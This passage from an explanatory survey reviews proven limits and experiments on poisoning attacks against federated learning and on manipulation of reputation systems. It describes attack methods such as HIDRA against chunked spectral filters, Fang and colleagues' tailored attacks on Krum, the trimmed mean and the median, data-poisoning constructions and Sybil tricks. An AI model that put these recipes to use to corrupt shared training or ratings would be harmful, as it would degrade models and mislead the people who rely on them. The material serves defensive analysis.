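With the coordinate-wise median, the same limit applies to each of a model's d parameters. If honest values have standard deviation s in every coordinate, attackers with 10% of the contributors can move all d coordinates by 0.14s at once. By Pythagoras's theorem, the combined update then moves by 0.14s√d, which is about 180 times s for a network with 1.7 million parameters.

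Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, list limits that grow with √d for the trimmed mean and the geometric median too. (The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.)

A distance of 180s can matter even though a single honest update typically lies about 1,300s from the honest average. Honest deviations point in different directions and largely cancel out over many clients and rounds, while attackers can push in the same direction every time.

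Rules of this kind miss false updates whose values are each normal but highly unusual in combination. Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters and a false update is one standard deviation too high in each, so no single value stands out. Along the diagonal, the direction in which all coordinates rise together, the update is 100 standard deviations from the honest average. Nearly all honest updates are within three standard deviations of that average along the diagonal if their coordinates vary independently.

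A *spectral filter* looks for such directions. It works because a small group can't move the average far without increasing the variance. If 10% of the updates lie 10s from the others in some direction, they move the average by 1s but raise the variance from about s² to about 10s². So if the variance is close to normal in every direction, the average can't be far off.

Diakonikolas and colleagues developed a practical filter on this basis. As Choudhary and colleagues describe it, the server proceeds as follows:

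1. It gives all updates equal weight and sets a threshold, which is a fixed multiple of the largest variance that honest updates have in any direction. It can estimate this variance from a small clean sample.
2. It computes the average and finds the direction in which the updates vary most.
3. If the variance in that direction is below the threshold, it returns the average and stops.
4. Otherwise, it measures how far each update lies from the average along that direction and squares the distance to get τᵢ.
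5. It multiplies each update's weight by 1 − τᵢ/τₘₐₓ, where τₘₐₓ is the largest of these values. The farthest update thus loses all its weight. The server then returns to step 2.

The resulting error is at most on the order of √e × σ, where σ is the largest standard deviation of the honest updates in any direction. This bound no longer depends explicitly on the number of parameters, although σ may be larger for some big models. No rule can achieve a better order if the operator knows only a limit on the variance of the honest updates. The older Tukey median achieves the same order, but the best known algorithms for computing it take time that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

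### When honest contributors differ

All these limits are multiples of the honest spread, so they are weaker when honest contributors disagree. *Fixing by Mixing* introduces a measure that makes this explicit and allows a comparison between rules. An aggregation rule F is *(f, κ)-robust* if, for any n vectors and any set S containing n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (the average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over S)

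where x̄ is the average of the vectors in S. The set S stands for the honest contributors. The server doesn't know who they are, so the inequality must hold for every possible S. A smaller κ means a better rule. The spread on the right adds up all coordinates and so grows with their number, which is why the coordinate-wise median can have a κ that doesn't depend on d even though its error does.

No rule can have a κ below

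f / (n − 2f)

which is 1/3 when 20 of 100 contributors are malicious. A small example shows where this comes from. Suppose 80 contributors send 0 and 20 send 1. If the 20 are malicious, the honest contributions are all 0 and have no spread, so the rule must return exactly 0. But the 20 may instead be honest people with unusual data, while 20 of those who sent 0 are malicious. The honest average is then 20/80 = 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.1875. The rule still returns 0, and its squared error of 0.0625 is one third of the variance.

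In this second case, the attackers send the most ordinary contribution possible. They do harm by helping to outvote an honest minority, and no filter could identify them. They don't have to know the rule either.

The same ambiguity limits how good a trained model can become. In each round, an honest client uses its data to compute a *gradient*, a vector that shows how its loss (the measure of its model's error) changes with each parameter. Let G² be an upper limit on the average squared difference between honest clients' gradients and their average. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that training with an (f, κ)-robust rule can reach a model where the gradient of the honest clients' average loss has a squared length of at most 4κG², plus a term that shrinks with the number of rounds. This gradient would be zero at a perfect solution.

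If all honest clients have the same data, G is zero and the error disappears with enough training. Otherwise some of it remains however many rounds are run, because an earlier theorem shows that no algorithm can always get below an error of the order of (f/n)G².

A fixed G is itself an optimistic assumption. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example from ordinary least-squares regression with two honest clients and one parameter θ. One client's gradient is θ and the other's is 0, so their average squared deviation is θ²/4, which has no upper limit. They therefore let the honest differences grow with the size of the overall gradient:

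average squared difference ≤ G² + B² × ‖overall honest gradient‖²

They proved that the breakdown point is then at most 1/(2 + B²). This bound is still one half when B is zero, but falls to one third when B² = 1 and one quarter when B² = 2.

The proof again uses two cases that look the same to the server. Two groups of f contributors pull towards different models, and one of the groups is malicious. The remaining contributors are honest, but their losses are so flat that they barely prefer one model to another. A clear majority of the contributors is therefore honest but gives the server little help in choosing between the two models. A larger B allows the remaining contributors' losses to be flatter.

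Below the breakdown point, the unavoidable error is proportional to

G² × f / (n − (2 + B²)f)

With 20 malicious contributors among 100, the fraction is 1/3 when B² = 0 and 1 when B² = 2. When B² = 3, the denominator is zero and the error has no upper limit.

Allouah and colleagues also ran an experiment with ten honest workers, each with images of only one handwritten digit. They added between one and nine malicious workers that reversed the sign of their gradients. The trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median all failed once more than a quarter of the workers were malicious. A breakdown point of one quarter would match B² = 2, though the theorem doesn't give the value of B for this dataset. The attack requires no knowledge of the aggregation rule, so even a crude attack can work when the honest workers' data differ greatly.

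### How much the theorems promise in practice

Many guarantees state only how the error grows. Fang and colleagues cite the trimmed mean, whose error is at most of the order of

c / (m√n) + 1 / √(mn)

for m devices with n training examples each, when c devices are malicious and the loss has a suitable bowl shape. This is the best possible order, but "of the order of" leaves out constant factors. The theorem would still be true if the actual error were 100 times larger. Fang and colleagues could therefore design tailored attacks that greatly increased the error rates of trained models without contradicting any theorem.

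*Fixing by Mixing* gives some of its limits with the constants included, so an operator can work out what they promise. With 20 malicious contributors among 100, the proven values are:

| Rule | Proven upper limit on κ |
|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 2.67 |
| Geometric median | 7.11 |
| Krum (the version that leaves out f vectors) | 8.00 |
| Best conceivable rule | at least 0.33 |

These guarantees are weak. If the server could pick one honest client at random and use only its update, the expected squared error would equal the honest variance, which corresponds to a κ of 1. The rules may well perform better than their proven limits, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

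The weakness carries over to training. Allouah and colleagues proved that training succeeds if κB² is less than 1. For the trimmed mean with 20% malicious contributors, this condition requires B² to be below 0.375. Their impossibility result rules out success only from B² = 3, so the two theorems don't cover the values in between.

The method that gave *Fixing by Mixing* its name is another example. Before applying a rule, the server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, itself included. If the original rule has coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most

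8f / (n − f) × (κ + 1)

For Krum with 5 malicious contributors among 100, mixing improves the proven limit on harm from 6.3 to 3.1. With 20 malicious contributors, mixing worsens the limit from 8 to 18. Yet in an experiment with 4 malicious contributors among 17 and very uneven data, mixing raised Krum's lowest accuracy across five attacks from about 10% to 70%. The proven limits were a poor guide in this case, although an untested attack might have done more damage than those five.

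### HIDRA

A guarantee can also fail to cover the program that an operator runs. Choudhary and colleagues exploited such a gap in spectral filters. Standard methods for finding the direction of greatest variance take time proportional to d³, where d is the number of parameters. They estimate that one processor core needs about 150 seconds for 10,000 parameters. With cubic scaling, 1.7 million parameters would take about 23 years. Existing implementations therefore split each update into chunks of, for example, 1,000 parameters and filter each chunk separately.

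Their attack, HIDRA, requires the attacker to know the filter and its threshold. For each chunk, the attacker does the following:

1. It computes or estimates the average of the honest updates.
2. It chooses the direction opposite to that average.
3. It places all its false updates at the same point in that direction, as far out as possible without pushing the variance above the threshold.

The variance is within the filter's threshold, so the filter removes nothing. The false updates pull the average towards zero, so the model learns very little. Knowing the threshold helps the attacker, because exceeding it triggers the filter.

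In a single chunk, the attack stays within the theoretical limit. With 20% malicious clients and a threshold of about 4.5 times the honest variance, as in earlier implementations, it moves the average by roughly one honest standard deviation. But the attacker can do this in every chunk at once, and the total displacement grows with the square root of the number of chunks. A network with 1.7 million parameters has 1,700 chunks, so the total displacement is about 41 times as large as in one chunk. The coordinate-wise median has the same weakness in an extreme form, because it treats each parameter as a separate chunk.

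Choudhary and colleagues tested HIDRA on image classifiers with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. In one version, the attacker saw all the honest updates. In the other, it estimated their average from the updates that its own 20 clients would have sent honestly. Accuracy fell by the following number of percentage points:

| Images | Attacker sees all updates | Attacker sees only its own |
|---|---|---|
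| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 87 | 86 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 70 | 65 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 62 | 26 |

Earlier attacks reduced accuracy by less than 5 points in the same setting. Seeing the honest updates hardly helped the attacker on the two simpler datasets, probably because all clients had similar data and 20 updates were enough to estimate the average. It helped much more on the photographs. Both attackers knew the rule and its threshold, so the experiment doesn't show how much that knowledge helped.

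Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computing problem is fundamental. They construct a set of updates for which any rule with an equally strong guarantee could also be used to find the direction of greatest variance with little extra work. However, they mention approximate methods that take about n²d steps for n clients. With 100 clients and 1.7 million parameters, that is around 17 billion steps, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, compared with 5 × 10¹⁸ for d³. A server with so few clients may not need chunks. The attack is also easy to recognise because all the false updates are identical, and Choudhary and colleagues concede that a defence designed for it could detect them.

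### Learning from others

Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, make a more general objection. They consider rules that compare each update with a reference and accept it if the difference is below a threshold δ. Some of these rules measure distance, as Krum does, and others measure behaviour, such as the change in the model's error on test examples.

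If a participant could set a distance rule to accept every good update and no bad one, they could build an excellent model alone by trying one update after another and keeping those the rule accepts. This would take far too long in practice, but it means that the participant already has the information needed to solve the task. Anyone who still has something to learn must therefore be using an imperfect rule, and an attacker can find a harmful update that the rule accepts. Over τ rounds, such updates can move the model by as much as δ × τ.

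Rules that measure behaviour have a similar problem, because participants can test updates only on their own data. If these data represent the whole task, the tests are accurate, but the participant could also train a good model without help. A participant whose data miss part of the task has much to gain from others but can't judge updates that concern that part. In one experiment, a participant with a tenth of the digit images used two such rules on the updates of nine honest users. The rules accepted 32% and 37% of the updates that were harmful when judged on the full dataset.

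Raynal and Troncoso also varied the threshold, δ, of a distance rule in a network of 20 participants, two of whom were malicious. Each participant shortened any update that lay farther than δ from its own. With δ = 0.5, the attackers made little progress in 50 rounds, but honest participants learned nothing even without an attack. With δ = 5, honest participants learned quickly, but the attackers could replace almost the entire model in just under 50 rounds. When participants calculated δ from the spread of the updates they received, attackers could nearly triple δ by sending updates that increased the spread.

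The damage can be hard to notice. In a test on diabetes prediction with two malicious users among ten, all three distance rules produced models that predicted "no diabetes" for every patient. Because most patients in the test data didn't have diabetes, the error rate was 32%, the same as the best result in the study whose set-up Raynal and Troncoso had copied.

The theoretical argument is less conclusive than these experiments might suggest. Raynal and Troncoso only sketch their proofs. The one for distance rules treats recognising harmful updates as equivalent to recognising useful ones, but a rule might catch the most dangerous updates without identifying which of the others are useful. More importantly, the proofs rule out a filter that makes no mistakes, but not a limit on the harm those mistakes can do, which is what κ provides. Raynal and Troncoso themselves say that some risk of manipulation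 may be acceptable in advertising but not in medicine.

### Attacks that only change the data

The guarantees above cover model poisoning. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that restricting an attacker to data poisoning sometimes gives no protection. Some operators think the guarantees are too pessimistic because they rely on this restriction, since their clients are trusted machines.

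They studied personalised federated learning, in which each user has a local model and the server has a global one. A penalty in the loss keeps the local models close to the global model. Suppose an attacker can bring the global model to some target by sending false gradients. Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that the attacker can then get as close to that target as it likes by computing everything correctly from a false dataset. The construction has three steps:

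1. The attacker takes the vector on which its false gradients eventually settle.
2. It finds a fake local model that would produce almost the same vector through correct computation.
3. It labels a large number of examples as the fake model would. Training recovers the fake model from these examples, and the global model moves to the target.

The theorem requires *convex*, or bowl-shaped, losses, training steps of constant size, and false gradients that converge over time. It also requires that any user who supplies enough data that fit a particular model eventually gets that model back, whatever the other users do. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this last property local PAC* learning and prove it for linear and logistic regression.

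Deep neural networks generally lack this property. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not what the network computes, so there is no single set of parameters to recover. The result can still apply to a network's last layer if the other layers are fixed and the attacker can create inputs that produce the required values in the layer before it.

Where the conditions hold, the limits on model poisoning also apply to data poisoning. No algorithm can give a guarantee if at least half the users are malicious. With 20 malicious users among 100, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than a quarter of the distance between the two most different honest models. The earlier example with 80 zeros and 20 ones had exactly this error.

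Farhadkhani and colleagues also carried out such an attack against ten honest users, each with 6,000 digit images. The attacker wanted a model that labels every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack needed only 2,000 specially made images, compared with the users' 60,000.

The attacker could work out the sum of the other users' gradients in the previous round, without seeing any of them, from the change in the global model, the step size and its own last contribution. It then assumed that the sum would stay about the same. The attack succeeded because the penalty grew with the square of the distance between the local and global models, so a single user's pull on the global model had no limit. When Farhadkhani and colleagues used the distance itself instead of its square, each user's pull had a fixed maximum and the false gradients no longer gave the attacker control of the model.

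## Proven limits on manipulation in reputation systems

The guarantees for learning systems fail if an attacker creates enough Sybil accounts, which is easy on a site where anyone can register. A seller can also cheat buyers without any false ratings, by first earning a good reputation through honest trading. Guarantees for reputation systems therefore have to hold even when attackers can create many accounts and participants change their behaviour over time.

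### A standard attacker

Muller, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *On Robustness of Trust Systems*, define one attacker for all systems that help people decide whom to deal with. They modelled it on the Dolev-Yao attacker, the default opponent in research on security protocols. Their attacker can do six things:

1. Understand the system completely, and use all the private information of its own accounts (but nobody else's).
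2. Create accounts.
3. Offer any deal through its seller accounts.
4. Honour or break any deal it has made.
5. Recommend or disparage anyone, truthfully or not.
6. Take any other action open to its accounts, such as accepting offers.

The attacker is assumed to understand the system completely, so no system counts as robust merely because its rule is secret. This is Kerckhoffs's principle again. But the attacker can't see what other users tell each other in private, and it has to act the same way in any two situations that look the same from its own accounts. It resembles the agr-only adversary in federated learning, who knows the aggregation rule but not the honest updates. It is a white-box attacker only if the system also publishes its current trust weights.

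Muller and colleagues proved that their list of abilities is complete, meaning that an attacker with all six can carry out every strategy the system's rules allow. These strategies include attacks that use no false ratings. In one of their examples, a restaurant recognises a famous food critic and serves the critic better food than other guests get. The critic's honest review then misleads its readers.

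Parcels can get lost even when the seller is honest, so their definition of robustness compares the attacker with an *ideal user*, who behaves as the designer assumed. The designer names a bad outcome, such as a seller keeping $1,000 from broken deals. The system is robust if the best attack is no more likely to reach this outcome than the ideal behaviour most likely to reach it. If an ideal seller has at most a 2% chance of reaching it and the best attack has a 52% chance, the attacker has an unfair advantage of 0.5.

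### Correctness against robustness

Muller and colleagues call a system *correct* if it calculates the right probabilities when all users are ideal. The beta reputation system is correct because its formula is exactly right for sellers who cheat at random with a fixed probability. They argue that designers have to trade off correctness against robustness.

Their example is a system that ignores recommendations. No false rating can affect it, but it also loses everything that honest raters know, so its estimates are worse when nobody is lying. The definitions also imply this trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The more kinds of behaviour a designer accepts as ideal, the easier robustness becomes, because the attacker is compared with a more varied set of users. If every possible strategy counts as ideal, the system is robust by definition, but it would then have to predict every kind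 of user correctly, which is much harder.

The definition also lets a designer make a system "robust" on paper by widening the list of ideal behaviours until it includes cheating. The result is meaningful only if the list is reasonable, which can't be checked mathematically. Muller and colleagues left it to later work to find real systems that meet their standard.

### When one attacker is as strong as a group

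Muller and colleagues proved that designers can often avoid the infeasible task of checking a system against every possible conspiracy, because two cooperating attackers have exactly the same chance of reaching a bad outcome as one attacker who can create accounts freely. The single attacker can open an account for each member of the conspiracy and control them all.

The theorem assumes that the system doesn't discriminate between users in advance, so swapping two users who behave identically must make no real difference. A site that gives extra weight to its own staff violates this assumption, because an outsider can't reproduce a corrupt employee's influence by opening more accounts. This matters in practice because research on Sybil accounts shows that some systems have to discriminate.

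### Which rules resist Sybil accounts

In many reputation systems, users state how much they trust certain others, which creates a network of trust. A *reputation function* turns this network into a score for every user. The function is *symmetric* if the scores depend only on the pattern of trust and no account gets special treatment, so that relabelling the accounts doesn't change their scores. Google's original PageRank, which scores web pages by the links they receive, is symmetric.

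Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric function can resist Sybil accounts. Suppose a site has 100 users and Alice has the best reputation. A spammer whom nobody trusts opens 100 new accounts and makes them rate one another exactly as the 100 existing users do. The network now has two identical halves, and a symmetric function has to give Alice's copy the same score as Alice, so the spammer owns an account that ties for first place.

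The spammer needs to see the ratings but doesn't need to know the rule, because the trick works on every symmetric rule. Keeping the rule secret therefore offers no protection against it. *Network Economics*, a lecture course (Loiseau, 2016), gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function can protect its ranking even if each attacker may add only one account.

To do better, the operator has to treat some accounts as special. Simone, Škorić and Zannone (2012), in *Flow-based reputation*, describe a common family of functions that calculate the list of scores r by repeating

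r ← α × Aᵀr + (1 − α) × p

until it stops changing. The matrix A contains the users' ratings of one another, scaled so that each user hands out a total of 1. The list p contains starting reputations, and α, between 0 and 1, determines how much the ratings count compared with p. If p is the same for everyone, the function is symmetric and the copying trick works. If the operator gives all the starting reputation to a few known accounts, the copied network receives nothing from them and every account in it scores exactly zero.

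Even so, one Sybil account can help an attacker whom some honest users do trust. The attacker gives all its trust to the Sybil account, which gives all its trust back. Reputation from honest users then circulates between the two, and the attacker's score rises by a factor of up to 1/(1 − α²). With α = 0.85, a common choice for PageRank, the limit is 3.6.

Loiseau lists two functions that do better. *Max-flow* treats each statement of trust as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust. A user's reputation is the largest flow that can reach them from a chosen starting account. This protects the value of the score because, if honest users trust the attacker with a total of 3, none of the attacker's accounts can receive more than 3, however many there are and however they are connected.

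It doesn't protect the ranking, because the attacker can lower other people's scores. Suppose Dana has a score of 4 and the attacker has a score of 3, and 2 of Dana's points reach her only through the attacker. If the attacker withdraws its trust, Dana drops to 2 and the attacker ranks above her.

*PathRank* protects both scores and rankings from manipulation. It scores users by the shortest chain of trust from the starting account. An attacker can break only the chains that run through its own accounts, and the users at the end of those chains already rank below it. However, PathRank ignores most of the evidence. A user with a hundred recommendations can rank below a user with one, if that one comes from someone closer to the starting account.

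Both guarantees hold against an attacker who knows the function and the starting account, but they leave two gaps. First, they limit each Sybil account's score but not the number of accounts that can have that score. Under max-flow, an attacker with a score of 3 can give 1,000 other accounts a score of 3 each. On a site that weights votes by reputation and adds them up, those accounts' votes would have a combined weight of 3,000.

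The other gap is that attackers can gain by working together. Two attackers who each receive trust of 3 from different honest users can channel all of it to a single account, which then scores 6. Neither could reach that score alone, even with unlimited accounts. Muller and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to max-flow, because max-flow gives one account a special role.

### Earning the right to influence others

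Trust statements are only one possible basis for a rater's weight. A recommender system can also check whether a rater's past opinions turned out to be useful. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), summarise a method of this kind, the *Influence Limiter*. It works separately for each person who receives recommendations, called the target:

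1. A rater rates an item, which changes the system's prediction of how much the target will like it.
2. If the target later rates the same item, the system checks whether the change made the prediction better or worse.
3. The rater gains credit for an improvement and loses credit for added error.
4. On the next item, the system scales down the rater's influence so that the worst possible damage doesn't exceed the rater's credit plus a small starting allowance of c/n.

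Suppose an operator wants to withstand n Sybil accounts and is willing to accept total damage of c. The system limits each account to at most c/n more harm than good, so n accounts together can do at most c. Resnick and Sami call such a system *(n, c)-robust*. This guarantee holds for any share of honest raters, under mild technical conditions on the attack.

The Influence Limiter uses the target's own ratings as outside evidence. An attacker can't outvote those ratings, so the usual breakdown point of one half doesn't apply.

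A new rater starts with almost no influence, whether honest or not, so the system discards useful information. Resnick and Sami proved that the amount discarded from each honest rater is at most of the order of log(n/c). The bound is logarithmic because a rater with more influence can improve predictions more, and so earns credit faster. Suppose c is 1 and each useful rating doubles a rater's credit. With n = 1,000 accounts, a rater starts at 0.001 and needs about 10 useful ratings to reach a credit of 1. With n = 1,000,000, the rater needs about 20. Protecting against a thousand times as many accounts therefore only doubles the number of useful ratings an honest rater needs. Still, many people rate just a handful of items and would never have much influence in either case.

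Resnick and Sami also proved that no design can avoid this loss, because any (n, c)-robust system must, in the worst case, discard information of the same order from each honest rater. The attackers in this proof know nothing and send random ratings. If there are many of them, some will look well informed for a while by luck, and the system can't tell them from real experts until it has seen many ratings. If the number of Sybil accounts is unlimited, a robust system has to ignore every rater.

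The guarantee covers net damage over all items, so it doesn't rule out the attack that De Kerchove and Van Dooren expected on iterative filtering, in which a rater earns trust with accurate ratings and then uses that trust to manipulate the ratings of a few chosen products. The accurate ratings help the target, so the predictions are hardly worse overall, but the manipulation can still harm the seller of a competing product.

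Knowing the rule may also help an attacker exploit a rating's delayed effects. The Influence Limiter measures only the immediate change that a rating makes to a prediction, and ignores how it affects later predictions once more people have rated. Resnick and Sami point out that an attacker can easily work out these delayed effects, which their bound doesn't cover, because recommenders typically use well-known algorithms.

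### Dealing only with people who deal fairly

Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, proved a guarantee for the users themselves. In his main example, people occasionally have chances to do each other favours. With each favour, the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains slightly more than 1 on average, but often gains nothing. A receiver who gains nothing can't tell bad luck from a giver who only pretended to help, and other users can't tell whether the receiver is lying.

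His protocol initially lets every pair of users interact, then adjusts the probability for each pair as results come in. Christiano compares the honest users' total payoff with what they would have earned had they known each other from the start and dealt with nobody else. Over an average of k interactions per user, each dishonest user costs them at most on the order of

ρ × k^(2/3)

where ρ is the most that anyone can gain or lose in one interaction. For k = 1,000, that is about 100ρ, leaving out constant factors. Christiano also proved that no protocol can push the cost below the order of ρ × √k, or about 32ρ in this case, because it takes that much experience just to identify a dishonest user statistically.

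The limit holds whatever the dishonest users do, even if they are a large majority. It also holds for every group of honest users at once, so people with opposite tastes can share the system. But each additional Sybil account adds to the total loss. If only 10% of users are honest, each of them bears the loss from about ten accounts. That comes to about 1,000ρ over 1,000 interactions, which is as much as anyone could have gained. After a million interactions per user, the loss would be about a tenth of the possible gain. The guarantee therefore suits users who interact very often, which most buyers do not.

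In the published version (2016), Christiano gives reputation systems' reliance on secrecy as one reason for this work. He writes that many of these systems are vulnerable to manipulation and have little protection beyond secret algorithms, low stakes or side information about who is malicious. He compares this situation to cryptography before the modern era.

### How much a rating can still reveal

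*Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Trust Systems* (Wang, 2017) uses information theory to measure how much a buyer can still learn from ratings when some raters are malicious. The less information the ratings carry about the truth, the stronger the attack. This measure doesn't depend on the aggregation rule, because no rule can extract information that the ratings don't contain.

In a simple case, a rater has had either a good or a bad experience with a seller, each with a probability of one half, and reports "good" or "bad". If a is the probability that the report is true, it carries

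1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

bits of information. A report that is always true carries 1 bit, and one that is true half the time carries none. But a report that is *never* true also carries 1 bit, because the buyer can simply believe the opposite.

For this reason, constant lying can be a poor strategy. Suppose only 20% of raters are honest and the buyer can't tell who they are. If the other 80% are attackers who always lie, a report is true 20% of the time. A buyer who knows this reverses every report and is right 80% of the time. The attackers do better by telling the truth in 37.5% of cases. A report is then true with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5, so the buyer learns nothing from it.

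If 80% of raters are honest, the attackers are too few to bring the probability down to one half, and lying every time is the best they can do. The following table compares several strategies:

| What malicious raters do | Bits per report, 20% honest | Bits per report, 80% honest |
|---|---|---|
| Always report "good" | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Report at random | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Always lie | 0.28 | 0.28 |
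| Tell the truth in 37.5% of cases | 0.00 | 0.46 |

When a seller buys praise, the paid raters always report "good". Researchers have studied this attack a great deal, but it isn't the most harmful strategy in either column. Wang criticises the field in general because researchers usually test defences against attacks far weaker than the worst case.

The attackers need to know roughly how many raters are honest, but a wrong estimate weakens their attack only slightly. If they assume 20% when the true share is 40%, their reports still reveal only 0.05 bits. Knowing how the buyer uses the ratings helps them more. Against a buyer who believes every report, the attackers do best by always lying, which makes the buyer wrong 80% of the time when 20% of raters are honest. Mixing truth and lies makes the buyer wrong only half the time, but it works against every buyer, including one who knows the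 attackers' exact strategy. Attackers who don't know how the buyer uses the ratings can therefore fall back on mixing.

A finer rating scale makes this attack harder. On a five-star scale, the attackers have to make all five ratings equally likely whatever the truth is, while honest raters keep adding weight to the true one. By the same reasoning, the attackers can erase all information only if at most one rater in five is honest, compared with one in two on a scale of "good" or "bad".

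These figures assume that the buyer treats all raters alike. Wang found that sorting raters into groups and judging each group separately makes a system more robust. Finer groups are better, and tracking every rater individually, as systems with personal trust weights do, works best. Individual tracking helps only if raters keep their accounts long enough to build up a record.

### The best rule for experts of equal skill

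Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, ask which aggregation rule an operator should choose if attackers will respond to it in the worst possible way. Each of n experts receives a "high" or "low" signal about a yes-or-no question, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. All experts are equally accurate, but their signals may be related in ways the operator doesn't know. Up to k of the experts are adversaries who know the right answer, see the honest reports and can work together.

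Guo and Kong measure a rule by its *regret*, the difference between its expected error and that of an ideal forecaster who sees only the honest reports and knows how the signals are related. If the error is the absolute difference between the forecast and the truth, the rule with the smallest worst-case regret is the trimmed mean that drops k reports at each end.

Suppose two of ten experts are adversaries. If all eight honest experts report "high" (1) and the adversaries report "low" (0), the trimmed mean drops both adversarial reports and gives a forecast of 100%, while a plain average gives 80%. If the honest experts instead split five to three in favour of "high", the adversaries can move the trimmed mean between 50% and 83%, but the plain average only between 50% and 70%. Trimming protects a clear consensus but makes close cases easier to manipulate. It is still the better choice by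 Guo and Kong's standard, which is based only on the worst case.

In the split case, the adversaries can move the forecast by a third, or k/(n − 2k). The same fraction limits κ in federated learning, and the additional regret from adversaries grows in proportion to it. Only the share of adversaries matters, so recruiting more experts doesn't help if the same share is corrupt.

This guarantee still holds if the operator publishes the rule, as do the worst-case guarantees for learning systems. If the operator needs a yes-or-no decision instead of a forecast, the best rule is to drop the same reports and then follow one of the remaining experts at random.

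These results require the share of adversaries to stay below a limit that depends on how accurate the experts are. They also require the experts to be equally accurate, which leaves no reason to trust one more than another. Guo and Kong also analysed a broader model with more varied experts and reports, in which even a small group of adversaries can do serious damage. An expert whose honest report would greatly change the forecast can do just as much harm by lying.

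## Experiments in federated learning

Worst-case guarantees cover the best attack anyone could carry out, so an operator can't use them to work out how much less an uninformed attacker would achieve. Researchers measure the difference by attacking the same system repeatedly and changing what the attacker knows. In the experiments below, the system is nearly always an image classifier, and the attacker wants the trained model to make as many mistakes as possible.

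### An attacker who knows the rule

Fang and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of this kind. Their attacker tries to push the model backwards in every round. Suppose 20 of 100 devices are malicious. Without an attack, the aggregation rule A would turn the devices' models into a new global model w. With the attack, it produces w′:

w = A(w₁, …, w₂₀, w₂₁, …, w₁₀₀)

w′ = A(w′₁, …, w′₂₀, w₂₁, …, w₁₀₀)

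The attacker chooses the 20 false models so as to maximise

sᵀ(w − w′)

where the vector s contains +1 for each parameter that would have risen in this round and −1 for each that would have fallen. If a parameter was about to rise to 0.53 and the attack brings it to 0.48 instead, it adds 0.05 to the total. If another was about to fall to 0.18 and ends up at 0.21, it adds 0.03.

Solving this exactly requires both kinds of knowledge, because the formula contains the rule and the honest models. The details depend on the rule.

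Against Krum, the attacker takes the last global model and shifts every parameter by the same amount in the wrong direction. The attacker starts with a shift that is too large and halves it until a simulated Krum selects the false model. The other 19 malicious devices send almost identical copies. Krum's score here counts a model's 78 nearest neighbours, and 19 of those are the copies, so the false model has to be close to only 59 honest ones.

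The attacker treats each parameter separately when attacking the trimmed mean and the median. All 20 of its devices send values above the highest honest value if the parameter was about to fall, and below the lowest if it was about to rise.

An attacker that can't see the honest devices' models first trains models honestly on its own 20 devices. It uses the average of these models to guess which way each parameter will move, and their spread to guess how far the honest values extend. It then sends values three to four standard deviations from the average.

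The main experiment used logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. Honest devices had somewhat different data, and the server knew that exactly 20 devices were malicious, which helps the defence. Both attackers in this table knew the rule:

| Rule | Error rate without attack | Attacker sees only its own devices | Attacker sees all devices |
|---|---|---|---|
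| Krum | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Random noise and deliberately mislabelled training data never raised the error above 0.15, so these rules do stop crude attacks.

Seeing the honest models helps attackers against the median because they have to choose which way to push each parameter. If they already knew the right directions, they could reach the median's theoretical limit by sending any extreme value. In a related test on a neural network, the attacker guessed 76% of the directions correctly from its own 20 devices. The other 24% of its pushes helped the training.

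The large gap for the trimmed mean, 0.23 against 0.52, is unusual. In four further tests with neural networks, on digits, clothing, tissue samples and breast-cancer data, letting the attacker see all the honest models added at most 0.09 to the error under the trimmed mean, and at most 0.08 under Krum and the median.

Knowledge also did little for an attacker who could only poison training data. Fang and colleagues gave this attacker every device's training data, and it spent ten days on a graphics processor computing 240 harmful examples. Under the trimmed mean, these examples raised the error from 0.12 to at most 0.13. An attacker who could write its updates directly, but saw only its own devices, raised the error to 0.27.

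### Guessing the wrong rule

To find out what knowledge of the rule is worth, Fang and colleagues computed attacks for one rule and used them against others. The attacker saw only its own devices. The rows show the rule that the attacker assumed, and the columns the rule that the server used:

| Attack computed for | Error under Krum | Error under trimmed mean | Error under median |
|---|---|---|---|
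| No attack | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Krum | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

(The matching figures in the first table differ by 0.01 or 0.02.)

How much a wrong guess weakens an attack depends heavily on the defender's rule. An attacker who assumed the trimmed mean achieved nothing against Krum, because Krum never selects a model with extreme values. An attacker who assumed Krum achieved less than a quarter of the possible effect against the trimmed mean. A wrong guess hardly mattered against the median. The attack for Krum raised the error to 0.18, while the attack for the trimmed mean, which is also the tailored attack for the median, raised it to 0.20.

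Knowing only part of the defence can even mislead an attacker. Fang and colleagues tested a filter that the server runs before the aggregation rule. The server keeps 100 test examples and checks how much the model's loss on them changes when it leaves out each device's contribution. It then discards the 20 most harmful contributions. When the server combined this filter with the trimmed mean, the attack designed for the trimmed mean left the error unchanged at 0.12. The attack designed for Krum raised it to 0.18, slightly higher than without the filter. An attacker who had correctly identified the trimmed mean but didn't know about the filter would therefore have done worse than one who had wrongly guessed Krum.

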